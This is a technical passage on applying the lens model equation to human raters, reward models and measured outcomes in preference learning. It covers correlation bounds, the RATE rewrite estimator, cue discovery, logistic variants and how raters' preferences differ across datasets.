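The raters' actual achievement of 0.18 is missing from this chain because a reward model does not have to reproduce their noise. Random errors in many thousands of choices largely cancel out when a developer fits a model to them. A noise-free copy of these raters, with exactly their weights, would have an achievement of 0.309, well above their own. This is the bootstrapping effect of the previous section, with the reward model as the model of the judge. The effect may be considerable, since *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* concludes from lens-model research that inconsistency usually limits human judgment more than bias does. In the example, however, the reward model's copying errors lower its achievement by more than removing the noise could raise it, so it ends up below its raters.

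A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) has similar parts. Each response has 20 features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Simulated annotators compare responses using the true weights plus random noise, while an automated "teacher" has no noise but uses weights that differ from the true ones by an adjustable amount. In lens-model terms, the annotators have perfect matching and imperfect predictability, and the teacher has the reverse. This design allows noise and bias to be studied separately, but it assumes that the humans' only fault is noise, so it leaves out the largest loss in the table above.

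The last step in the chain, setting $R_M$ to 1, replaces the reward model with a three-cue formula. The same step would remove noise from a person's judgments, but a reward model has no noise to remove. The formula does better here only because the example assumes that everything else the reward model responds to is irrelevant to the outcome. With a $C_{MO}$ of just 0.09, the actual score would be more accurate than the formula. A reward model built on a capable language model may well respond to useful features that nobody has listed as cues, so an analyst should estimate $C_{MO}$ before calling the unexplained part a fault.

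The loss attributed to each fault also depends on the order in which the analyst counts them. The table corrects nothing at first and introduces the raters' weights before the copying errors. Compared with the raters, the reward model gives the accuracy cue 0.1 too little weight and the length cue 0.3 too much. Suppose the analyst introduces these copying errors first, as if the raters had the ideal weights of 0.6, 0 and −0.2. The reward model's weights would then be 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and its overall accuracy without the unexplained part would be 0.552. Copying now lowers overall accuracy by 0.08, because the same errors do less damage when they distort good weights. The raters' weights lower it by 0.39, and the total loss is still 0.47.

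Neither order is the correct one. For a developer deciding what to repair, it is more useful to start from the present score of 0.120 and work out what each repair would achieve by itself:

- Replacing the reward model with the three-cue formula would raise the correlation to 0.163.
- Making it copy the raters' weights correctly, with $R_M$ unchanged, would raise it to 0.227.
- Giving the raters ideal weights, with the same copying errors and the same $R_M$, would raise it to 0.405.

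So training the raters is the best single investment in this example, provided it works. The third figure also depends on the copying errors staying the same size if the raters changed, which a developer could check only by retraining.

A reward model can predict the outcome better than the raters it was trained on. Suppose the developer adds training pairs designed to counteract length and flattery, and a second reward model ends up with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its achievement is 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the first model and 0.18 for the raters. But its fidelity is only 0.29, compared with 0.39 for the first model, so a developer who chose between the two by their agreement with raters would choose the one with lower achievement.

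### Two good matches do not guarantee a third

Both reward models have a $G_{MH}$ of 0.91, but one matches the outcome at 0.26 and the other at 0.81. Even if the raters weight the cues roughly as the outcome does, and the reward model weights them roughly as the raters do, the reward model may not be roughly right, because the errors can add up. A short proof shows how large the combined error can be.

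Let *o*, *h* and *m* be the cue-based predictions of outcome, raters' scores and reward scores, each rescaled to a variance of one. The *G*s are the correlations between them. Split *o* and *m* into a part that follows *h* and a part that does not:

$$o = G_{HO}\,h + \sqrt{1-G_{HO}^2}\;u \qquad\qquad m = G_{MH}\,h + \sqrt{1-G_{MH}^2}\;v$$

Both *u* and *v* have a variance of one and are uncorrelated with *h*. Multiplying the two expressions and taking the average gives

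$$G_{MO} = G_{HO}\,G_{MH} + \rho_{uv}\sqrt{(1-G_{HO}^2)(1-G_{MH}^2)}$$

where $\rho_{uv}$ is the correlation between *u* and *v*. That correlation can be as low as −1, so

$$G_{MO} \;\ge\; G_{HO}\,G_{MH} - \sqrt{(1-G_{HO}^2)(1-G_{MH}^2)}$$

If both matches are 0.9, the lower bound is 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. When the two matches are equal, the bound simplifies to $2G^2 - 1$, which falls quickly as $G$ decreases. It is 0.28 when both matches are 0.8, and practically zero when both are 0.71, the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found for judges with more than three cues.

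The proof uses only the fact that the *G*s are correlations, so it also works when cues correlate with one another. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, address the general problem of how large two correlations must be to guarantee a third of a given size. They had in mind researchers who combine correlations from two publications. *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the related rule that the sign of the third correlation is certain only if the squares of the other two add up to more than 1.

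The worst case may be rare. *When is correlation transitive?* explains that for "generic" variables, when two correlations are positive, the third tends to be positive too. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, $G_{MO}$ is the product of the other two matches, so two matches of 0.9 give 0.81.

Reward models, however, do not differ from their raters in random directions. The variable *u* describes what the raters would have to change to match the outcome, and *v* describes how the reward model differs from the raters. In the example, the raters needed to put more weight on accuracy and less on length and agreement, but the first reward model moved weight from accuracy to length. Its $\rho_{uv}$ is −0.51, so it matches the outcome at 0.26 rather than the 0.44 that the product rule predicts. The second model moved in almost exactly the direction the raters needed. If length appeals to hurried raters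 and is easy for a reward model to detect, the first pattern may be common, and a developer should not count on the average case.

The same bound applies to the plain correlations, but it is less informative there. If the raters' achievement is 0.18 and the fidelity is 0.39, the reward model's achievement could be anywhere between −0.84 and 0.98. To learn $r_{MO}$, the developer has to measure the outcome on responses that the reward model has scored. A study of rater accuracy on one set of answers and a study of fidelity on another are not enough.

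It applies to the residuals too. Suppose raters notice dangerous drug interactions, which affect the outcome, and also dislike exclamation marks, which don't, and the analyst has recorded neither. If a reward model learns only about the exclamation marks, $C_{MH}$ and $C_{HO}$ will both be positive, but $C_{MO}$ will be zero because the preference the model learned from raters is unrelated to the outcome.

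### Earlier lenses with more than one judge

Researchers in aviation added automated judges to the lens model long before reward models existed. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, used an "n-system" lens model, which allows any number of judges, to reanalyze an experiment on aircraft collision detection. They compared people's judgments with those of several algorithms that might serve in an automatic warning system. The lens model reproduced the main effects of different displays that a conventional analysis of variance had already shown. It also gave more insight into which information people relied on and how their judgments were similar to and different from the algorithms'. This is the comparison between *M* and *H*, except that these algorithms weren't trained on the people's judgments.

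Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, came closer to the full set of three comparisons. In a simplified task of predicting conflicts between aircraft, they measured the person's achievement, the automation's achievement and the conflict between the two sets of judgments. They also measured how far people compromised with the automation, adapted to it and could predict it. People with higher achievement predicted the automation better. In their method the person learns from the machine, whereas a reward model learns from people, but the same correlations apply in both cases.

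In other research, the machine's output is one of the person's cues. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) reviews work on people who base their judgments partly on an automated aid's advice, and proposes giving them information about how the aid produces its advice and how well it performs. In preference learning, an AI system's assessment belongs in the cue list if raters see it before they choose. If the assessment comes from the reward model itself, high fidelity may show only that the raters followed the score, so the analyst needs some ratings from people who have not seen the score.

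These older methods may still be worth borrowing, even though the subject has changed. Kirlik argued in *Cognitive Engineering* that technology changes so quickly that any particular finding about how people use it soon loses practical relevance, while a good measurement technique lasts longer.

Apparently no published study has computed all three equations for a reward model. The closest studies each cover part of the comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how features such as verbosity correlate with human choices and with the choices of trained preference models, but it has no separate outcome. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the lens model equation to language models' answers about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The true author is known, so the equation can compare judge and outcome, but the judges are chatbots and their base models, and the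 analysis includes no raters whose choices trained them.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, fit the same cues to an organization's past decisions and to a language model's decisions on the same cases. This resembles the equation for reward model and raters, with the organization in the raters' place. They measure agreement by the cosine between the two lists of weights, which equals *G* in the invented example because the cues there are uncorrelated and standardized. When cues correlate, the cosine and *G* can differ greatly. In the earlier recipe example, the cosine would be 0 because the judges rely on different cues, but *G* was 0.9 because they would still rank most recipes alike. Weller and Barkett also use a penalized logistic regression, which is sensible for yes-or-no decisions with many cues, but the lens model equation no longer holds exactly for it.

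## How are cues found and measured in AI responses?

The developer in the previous section's example already had a table with one row per answer and one column per cue. Real analysts start with free text, so they must choose the cues and measure them in each answer before fitting a regression. They can do this in four main ways, each of which can miss different things.

### Four routes from text to cues

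The simplest method is to list features in advance. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 47 features to compare human raters with language models acting as judges. Simple programs measured some of them, such as word count and the amount of bold text, while a language model scored the responses on others, such as creativity and factuality. Many features were correlated, so the study grouped those and replaced each group with a single combined score. Grouping makes the weights more stable, but the analyst can no longer tell which feature in a group the raters respond to. A preset list also leaves out any feature nobody thought of. If raters dislike answers that open with a compliment, the regression cannot show it unless someone listed compliments as a feature.

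A codebook gives written rules for deciding when each feature is present, and a language model applies them to every text. The analyst can use knowledge of the subject to choose the features, as Weller and Barkett did with 45 features drawn from case law. A codebook for medical answers might ask whether the response says when to see a doctor. The codebook can omit features that matter, and the coding model can make systematic mistakes. If that model codes confident prose as accurate, the "accuracy" column will partly record confidence. A reward model built on a similar language model may make the same error, and will then appear to reward accuracy when it is partly rewarding confidence. Having people code a sample of the same responses would show how serious the problem is. This check is worth doing for any preset feature that a language model scores.

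The analyst can also discover features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild a text's numerical representation from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active for any one text. This restriction tends to make each feature correspond to a recognizable concept. A language model can then name the concept after reading the texts that activate the feature most.

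The results depend on which representation the autoencoder is trained on. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the general-purpose text embeddings of two responses. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains the autoencoder on a language model's internal activations, then builds a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the features. If an analyst uses all of those features as cues, $R_M$ is 1 by construction, as it was for the rubric-based rewards. But because the features are the reward model's own, they leave out anything that raters notice and the reward model does not represent, so the raters will look less predictable than they are.

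Discovered features can also miss small but important details. Changing a train time from 23:10 to 23:40 probably barely changes an embedding, even though it determines whether the answer is right. Movva and colleagues were also unlikely to find accuracy because they removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions, before looking for features.

The fourth route is to rewrite responses so that one feature changes, then measure how the score changes. This can show whether the feature itself affects the score, but it cannot discover cues, because the analyst has to name the feature first. It also works only for features that an editor can change without altering the rest of the text.

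### Why RATE rewrites a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed the most careful version of this method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. They want to know how much a reward model's score *s* would change, on average, if a response had a certain attribute rather than lacking it and stayed the same in every other way:

$$\text{effect} = E\left[s(y_{\text{with}}) - s(y_{\text{without}})\right]$$

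A dataset contains each response either with a given attribute or without it, never both. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute doesn't isolate the attribute's effect. For example, if negative film reviews also contain more typos, the comparison mixes the effect of negativity with the effect of typos.

A language model can write the missing version of a response. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the attribute and nothing else, but it also corrected spelling and tidied the prose. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel and measured how much starting with a vowel affects the score, which should be hardly at all. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel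 lowers the score by two points.

RATE therefore asks for a second rewrite, which changes the attribute back. The review now started with a vowel again, but its spelling was still correct, and it scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because both have been through GPT-4o's tidying. If $y'$ is the first rewrite and $y''$ the second, the estimate for one response is

$$s(y'') - s(y') \;\text{ if the original had the attribute,} \qquad s(y') - s(y'') \;\text{ if it did not.}$$

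RATE averages these over the dataset. It can also average separately over responses that have an attribute and responses that lack it, since removing the attribute may matter more or less than adding it.

Across the full set of reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the other two methods' estimates became less accurate. They also tested RATE on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed steady, while the single-rewrite estimate shifted. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is fairly cheap.

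Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this because GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it is changing the attribute. Rewrites that change length may not, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add examples, while a model asked to shorten one may cut caveats, and these changes would not cancel. The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. This fails if, for example, a reward model rewards length only in badly formatted answers, because GPT-4o's rewrites are all well formatted. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the rewrites is a matter of judgment.

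For several leading reward models, simply comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be largely an artifact of such comparisons.

### Causal effects and regression weights

A regression weight shows how the score differs between responses that differ in one cue but are alike in all the other *recorded* cues. It controls for more than a simple comparison does, but it may not equal the cue's causal effect. If raters want complete recipes and nobody has recorded completeness, the weight on length will partly reflect completeness. Padding a recipe would then raise its score by less than the weight suggests, and might not raise it at all.

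An analyst cannot replace the regression weights in the lens model equation with RATE's causal effects, because the two middle terms in the equation's derivation vanish only when the weights come from least squares. Ecological validity also does not require causation. A list of references may be a valid cue because careful writers tend to include one, even though adding references to a wrong answer does not make it right. But the causal effect is the relevant quantity if the question is whether a language model could raise its score by padding its answers.

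Analysts can use regression and RATE together. When length has a large regression weight but RATE finds little effect, length is probably a proxy for something missing from the table. Human raters can also judge the rewritten pairs, as they did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so analysts can make this comparison for people as well as reward models.

### A recipe for preference pairs

The following procedure adapts the three regressions to pairs of responses.

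1. Collect pairs of responses. For each pair, obtain a rater's choice, both reward scores and a measured outcome for both responses.
2. Measure every cue in both responses, A and B, and subtract B's value from A's. Decide at random which response counts as A. Add a cue for which response the rater saw first, because position may influence the choice.
3. Divide the prompts into ten groups. On nine of them, fit three regressions that use the same cue differences to predict the choice (1 for A, −1 for B), the difference in reward score and the difference in outcome. Predict all three for the tenth group. Repeat until every pair has held-out predictions, meaning predictions from regressions that did not use it.
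4. Correlate the held-out predictions with one another to get the three values of *G*, and with the actual values to get the three values of *R*. Correlate the prediction errors to get the three values of *C*.

Subtracting removes whatever the two responses share, including the difficulty of the prompt. It also removes any cue that never differs within a pair. For example, if both responses always agree with the user, researchers cannot tell from the data how much weight raters give to agreement.

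All pairs from the same prompt should go in the same group, because they resemble one another. Laubrock similarly kept each human text together with all the AI texts derived from it, so that recognizing a topic could not improve the results.

Assessing a regression on the data used to fit it inflates *R*, as in the earlier example of the insurance managers. Held-out predictions avoid this, but the lens model equation then no longer holds exactly, because predictions can correlate with errors on new data. The extra terms from these correlations should be small in a large sample, and reporting them lets readers check.

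Even with held-out data, random errors in the two sets of estimated weights make the predictions less alike, so the estimate of *G* is too low. Suppose that the true *G* between raters and outcome is 0.9, that $R_H$ and $R_O$ are as in the previous section's example, and that the unexplained parts are unrelated. With 45 cues, the procedure above would give a *G* of about 0.67 from 300 pairs and 0.88 from 5,000. An analyst with the smaller sample might attribute the low estimate to the raters when the cause is too little data.

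Researchers usually fit a separate regression for each person, and these regressions overfit, which makes matching look worse than it is. Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder, in *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, found signs of this problem in five datasets on how well people predict what they will remember. A hierarchical model fits everyone together and pulls each person's estimates toward the group's. This would suit raters who have each judged only a few dozen pairs. It does little for a single reward model, but a reward model can easily score as many responses as the analyst wants, so the scarce data are likely to be measured outcomes.

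Comparing individual weights takes even more data. Polo and colleagues repeated their comparison of human and model judgments on subsets of a sample of up to 5,000 pairs. They recovered 46% of the statistically significant differences found in the full sample when they used half of the pairs, and only 8% when they used a tenth.

### When the choice is only A or B

Ordinary regression on choices coded as 1 and −1 can predict impossible values, such as a 110% chance of choosing A. Having only two values for *H* also lowers its correlations, and the drop is larger if the outcome has only two values too. An underlying correlation of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.33, assuming normal distributions and even splits.

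Logistic regression fits choices better. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of cues in place of the scores:

$$P(\text{rater chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j b_j (x_{A,j} - x_{B,j})}}$$

Here $x_{A,j}$ is the value of cue *j* in response A, and $b_j$ is its weight.

Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, used a logistic lens model equation for nurses who judged whether patients were at risk of rapid deterioration. The judgment and the outcome were both yes or no, and *G* was the correlation between their predicted probabilities. A predicted probability is a curved function of the cues, so it can correlate with the residuals. The two middle terms of the derivation then no longer drop out, and the logistic equation has three residual terms instead of one.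 The usual *C* is the correlation between the two residuals, and the other two terms correlate each residual with the other model's prediction. Without those two terms, the equation may not account for all of achievement.

Logistic regression on the nurses' data produced standard errors so large that Yang and colleagues dropped one cue, the patient's level of consciousness. The data covered only 20 distinct patients, and some of the five cues correlated at about 0.6. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (2016) compared several methods on the same yes-or-no data. The logistic version explained the largest share of achievement, but it was more vulnerable to correlated cues when there were few cases. For up to a quarter of participants, the methods disagreed about which cue mattered most. Any claim about a rater's most important cue should therefore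 hold under both linear and logistic regression.

Another option is to treat each choice as a rough record of an unseen strength of preference, on what statisticians call a latent scale. In Polo and colleagues' model, raters choose one response if this strength is above a certain cutoff, choose the other if it is below a lower cutoff, and declare a tie in between. The analyst can then compute *G* from the weighted sums themselves, before the formula turns them into probabilities. If *V* is the variance of the raters' weighted sum, their predictability on this scale is

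$$R_H = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V + \pi^2/3}}$$

where $\pi^2/3$ is the variance of the random part in a logistic model. This value is usually higher than the $R_H$ from choices coded as 1 and −1, because it does not count the loss of strength as unpredictability. It is also the fairer one to compare with $R_M$, since reward scores already record strength.

If raters used a graded scale, their full answers may be worth keeping, because adjusting yes-or-no judgments by the judge's stated confidence raised achievement slightly in the 2016 comparison.

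### Intervals, and why the responses must be the same

The textbook confidence interval for a correlation is too narrow for *G* because it assumes the weights are known, when they are only estimated. Bootstrap resampling is better. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, repeats the whole procedure on them, and records *G*. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values give a rough interval. All copies of a prompt must go into the same group in step 3, or the regressions will be tested on pairs used to fit them.

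To decide whether the raters or the reward model match the outcome better, the analyst should compute $G_{HO} - G_{MO}$ in every repetition and put an interval on the difference. Both values use the same outcome regression, so their errors tend to move together, and checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference.

Like achievement, *C* requires choices, scores and outcomes for the same responses. In principle, researchers could calculate *G* alone from separate samples by estimating the weights in each and applying them to a common set of responses, but the samples would have to be similar. Suppose a company knows the outcome only for answers it showed to users, and it showed only answers with high reward scores. Scores would vary little among those answers, so the reward model's achievement would look worse than it is across all answers.

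### When factual accuracy is missing

Accuracy takes a lot of work to measure and is easy to leave out. The table below shows what happens to the previous section's example if the analyst records only length and agreement with the user. The responses, choices, scores and outcomes are unchanged.

| | Accuracy recorded | Accuracy omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the outcome, $R_O$ | 0.63 | 0.20 |
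| Raters and outcome, $G_{HO}$ | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| Reward model and outcome, $G_{MO}$ | 0.26 | −0.45 |
| Reward model and raters, $G_{MH}$ | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Raters and outcome, $C_{HO}$ | 0 | 0.27 |
| Reward model and outcome, $C_{MO}$ | 0 | 0.25 |

Achievement is still 0.18 for the raters and 0.12 for the reward model, because it does not depend on the list of cues. But everything that both gained from using accuracy as a cue has moved from *G* to *C*. The only remaining cue that predicts the outcome is agreement, which both weight in the wrong direction, so *G* turns negative. It is now lower for the raters than for the reward model, although the raters have the better weights. A developer who relied on *G* would therefore retrain the raters instead of the reward model, and one who relied on $R_O$ might conclude that the responses contain little useful information.

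A negative *G* would arouse suspicion, but the distortion is harder to notice when accurate answers also tend to be longer. If accuracy and length correlate at 0.5 and the weights are the same as before, the full analysis gives a *G* with the outcome of 0.63 for raters and 0.56 for the reward model. Omitting accuracy changes these to 0.43 and 0.57. Both values look plausible, but the reward model again wrongly ranks above the raters, because the analysis now attributes some of accuracy's effect to length, which the reward model weights more heavily.

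*Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* reports that omitted cues, omitted interactions and wrongly specified curves can all severely bias the conventional *G*. Hierarchical estimates were much more accurate in its simulations. They make *G* less sensitive to missing cues, but they don't identify those cues.

A clearly positive *C* between raters and outcome is the most direct warning of a missing cue, provided it persists after curved terms and interactions are added. A *C* near zero does not rule out a missing cue. If raters cannot check facts, accuracy affects the outcome but not their choices, so omitting it lowers $R_O$ and leaves $C_{HO}$ at zero. Measuring accuracy imprecisely has the same effects as omitting it, but weaker.

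The analyst can also remove each recorded cue in turn and recompute *G*. If removing one cue reverses the comparison between raters and reward model, adding an unrecorded cue could reverse it too. To find unrecorded cues, it helps to read the pairs in which the choice and the outcome both favored the response that the recorded cues predicted would lose.

The surest way to test accuracy as a cue is to verify the facts in a few hundred pairs, add the results as a column, and see whether *G* and *C* change. A small rewriting test takes less work. A program can replace a correct date or dose with a wrong one and change nothing else, so no second rewrite is needed to cancel unwanted changes. If the reward score hardly changes, the reward model isn't responding to that kind of error, and a positive $C_{MO}$ must have some other source.

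## Which cues do human raters rely on?

The raters' regression needs less data than the other two because it uses only responses and choices, which developers already have. Movva and colleagues ran the broadest version, using their automatically discovered features to explain the choices in seven preference datasets.

### What wins in seven datasets

The datasets differ in who chose the preferred response. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who visit a website to compare two chatbots. HH-RLHF (from Anthropic), PRISM and Community Alignment use recruited annotators. In the Reddit data, the preferred comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment. The remaining two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture, for which GPT-4o supplied preference ratings, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Most of the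 analysis focuses on the first five.

For each dataset, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model wrote a description of each feature. To check it, another model marked 300 further pairs using only that description, and the researchers dropped any feature whose marks did not correlate significantly with its actual values. For each remaining feature, they fitted a separate logistic regression to predict whether response A beats response B, controlling for the difference in word count. The effect on win rate is how much A's predicted chance of winning changes when it has more of the feature than B rather than less, at the same length. Since A and B are in random order, an effect of +19 points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time, and an effect of −31 points means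 that it wins about 34.5% of the time.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
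| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of an answer | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

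Raters across the datasets tended to favor direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare datasets on the same features, the researchers had a language model label those features in 10,000 response pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users favored responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment raters disfavored such responses.

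A matching index from one dataset may therefore not hold for another, and a developer who mixes datasets may train on contradictory preferences. The reversals could come from differences in the prompts and responses rather than differences between people. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions, but PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, which differed mainly in tone and in willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, which differed mainly in topic.

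A feature's name can also mislead. The −34 for sustainability apparently came from raters penalizing irrelevant advice. In one pair, someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the result, since three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model that learned to penalize sustainability itself would mark down good answers to people who had asked about it.

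Each regression includes only one feature and length, so these effects are not the cue weights used in the lens model equation. If heavily formatted answers in Chatbot Arena are also better organized, some of the 19 points are due to organization.

Used together, the features predict raters' choices moderately well. Their mean AUC over the five main datasets is 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same choices. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn pair that A won gets a higher predicted probability of A winning than a randomly drawn pair that A lost, so guessing scores 0.5.) The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so raters in HH-RLHF must have been responding to a good deal that the features miss.

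Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they chose a response, and the researchers compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. The explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient because praise for a list and a complaint about one would both have matched a feature about lists.

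Movva and colleagues did not measure outcomes, so their results show which cues raters used (cue utilization) but not whether cues such as lists or direct answers predict a benefit to users (ecological validity). They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results don't show how much raters care about accuracy when a right answer exists. Two studies from 2023 come closer to showing this.

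### Factual errors and flattery

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the errors with a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

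A second experiment suggests that factual errors had a small weight because raters failed to notice them, rather than because they cared little about them. Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, collected new judgments on 1,500 outputs, and carefully checked 300 of those themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality (0.68), though the researchers could not say which influenced the other.

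The factuality column in the quality regression therefore records errors that crowdworkers noticed, and the weight on actual errors may be even smaller. Crowdworkers' general impressions also affected the column. When the researchers showed them a text written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to ignore the prompt when judging facts.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, put all their cues into one regression, which is closer to the raters' side of the lens model. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained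 on the same data.

No single feature dominated. The strongest raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, or about 12 points on Movva and colleagues' scale. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, much like the raters in the earlier invented example, who gave positive weights to both accuracy and agreement.

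Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when the two cues conflict. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each: a correction with an explanation and a persuasive text that agreed with the mistake. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the persuasive responses did not flatter them. Their errors on hard items probably came as much from missing information as from weighting the cues wrongly, and access to a search engine might have helped more than training.

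Newer work suggests that weights also depend on the topic. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses the win-rate measure described above to compare people with language models acting as judges. The two agreed on roughly 70% of pairs in a combined preference dataset but only about 30% on legal advice. Random choices would agree half the time, so on legal questions the language models must have been rewarding something that people disliked.

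### Three panels with the same pooled result

Suppose raters' pooled choices favor a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. At least three kinds of panel could produce that figure. On a panel with shared weights, everyone picks the flattering answer in the same 60 of 100 pairs, perhaps those in which the frank answer is short. On a panel with different weights, 60% of the raters always pick the flattering answer and 40% never do. On an inconsistent panel, each rater has a 60% chance of picking the flattering answer in every pair.

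| Panel | Flattery wins | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Two raters agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Different weights | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Inconsistent raters | 60% | 52% | 52% |

(The 52% is 0.6² + 0.4².) Preference datasets usually contain one choice by one rater for each pair, so they lack the last two columns. If the data identify the raters, fitting a separate regression for each rater can still help distinguish the two panels, because the weights on flattery would be far apart on the panel with different weights and nearly identical on the inconsistent one.

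When raters give scores, the same comparisons show how large each part is. Think of a score as the sum of a part that all raters share, a personal part that is stable for one rater, and noise. If their variances add up to one, then

$$r_{\text{same rater, repeated}} = V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{personal}} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{two raters}} = V_{\text{shared}}$$

In the earlier invented example, a rater's repeated scores correlated at 0.60. If the scores of two different raters correlate at 0.40, then 40% of the variance in scores is shared between raters, 20% is specific to the individual rater and 40% is noise.

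Averaging over *k* raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the rest by *k*. If *g* is the correlation between the shared part and the outcome, the achievement of the averaged score is

$$r_{HO} = g\,\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{shared}}}{V_{\text{shared}} + (1 - V_{\text{shared}})/k}}$$

With *g* at 0.30 and the shared variance at 0.40, one rater has an achievement of about 0.19 and ten raters together reach 0.28, but no number of raters can exceed 0.30. Adding raters therefore averages out noise and personal taste, but it doesn't correct weights that everyone has wrong. Detecting that error requires a measured outcome. Agreement between raters can't reveal it, because the panel with shared weights agrees perfectly.

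### Raters who want different things

Movva and colleagues looked for differences in how individual raters weight features in Community Alignment, where many raters had judged enough conversations to estimate their own weights. They used a hierarchical model to keep random error from exaggerating the differences between raters. For each feature, the model estimated the mean and standard deviation, $\tau$, of the raters' weights.

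Raters differed most in whether they preferred prose or lists. The mean weight on prose was −0.37, and $\tau$ was 0.42, nearly twice its value for any other feature. By this estimate, 18% of raters prefer prose, even though the pooled data show a strong preference for lists. This preference varied with age, gender and education, while opinions about sustainability varied with country and politics. Across two random halves of the raters, the rankings of features by disagreement correlated at 0.77, so the pattern is fairly stable.

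Neither group is mistaken about formatting, so a developer can adapt the reward to each individual instead of retraining the raters. Learning each rater's weight on this one feature from 16 conversations improved the AUC by only about one percentage point. However, adjusting formatting alone lets a developer personalize layout without also personalizing political content.

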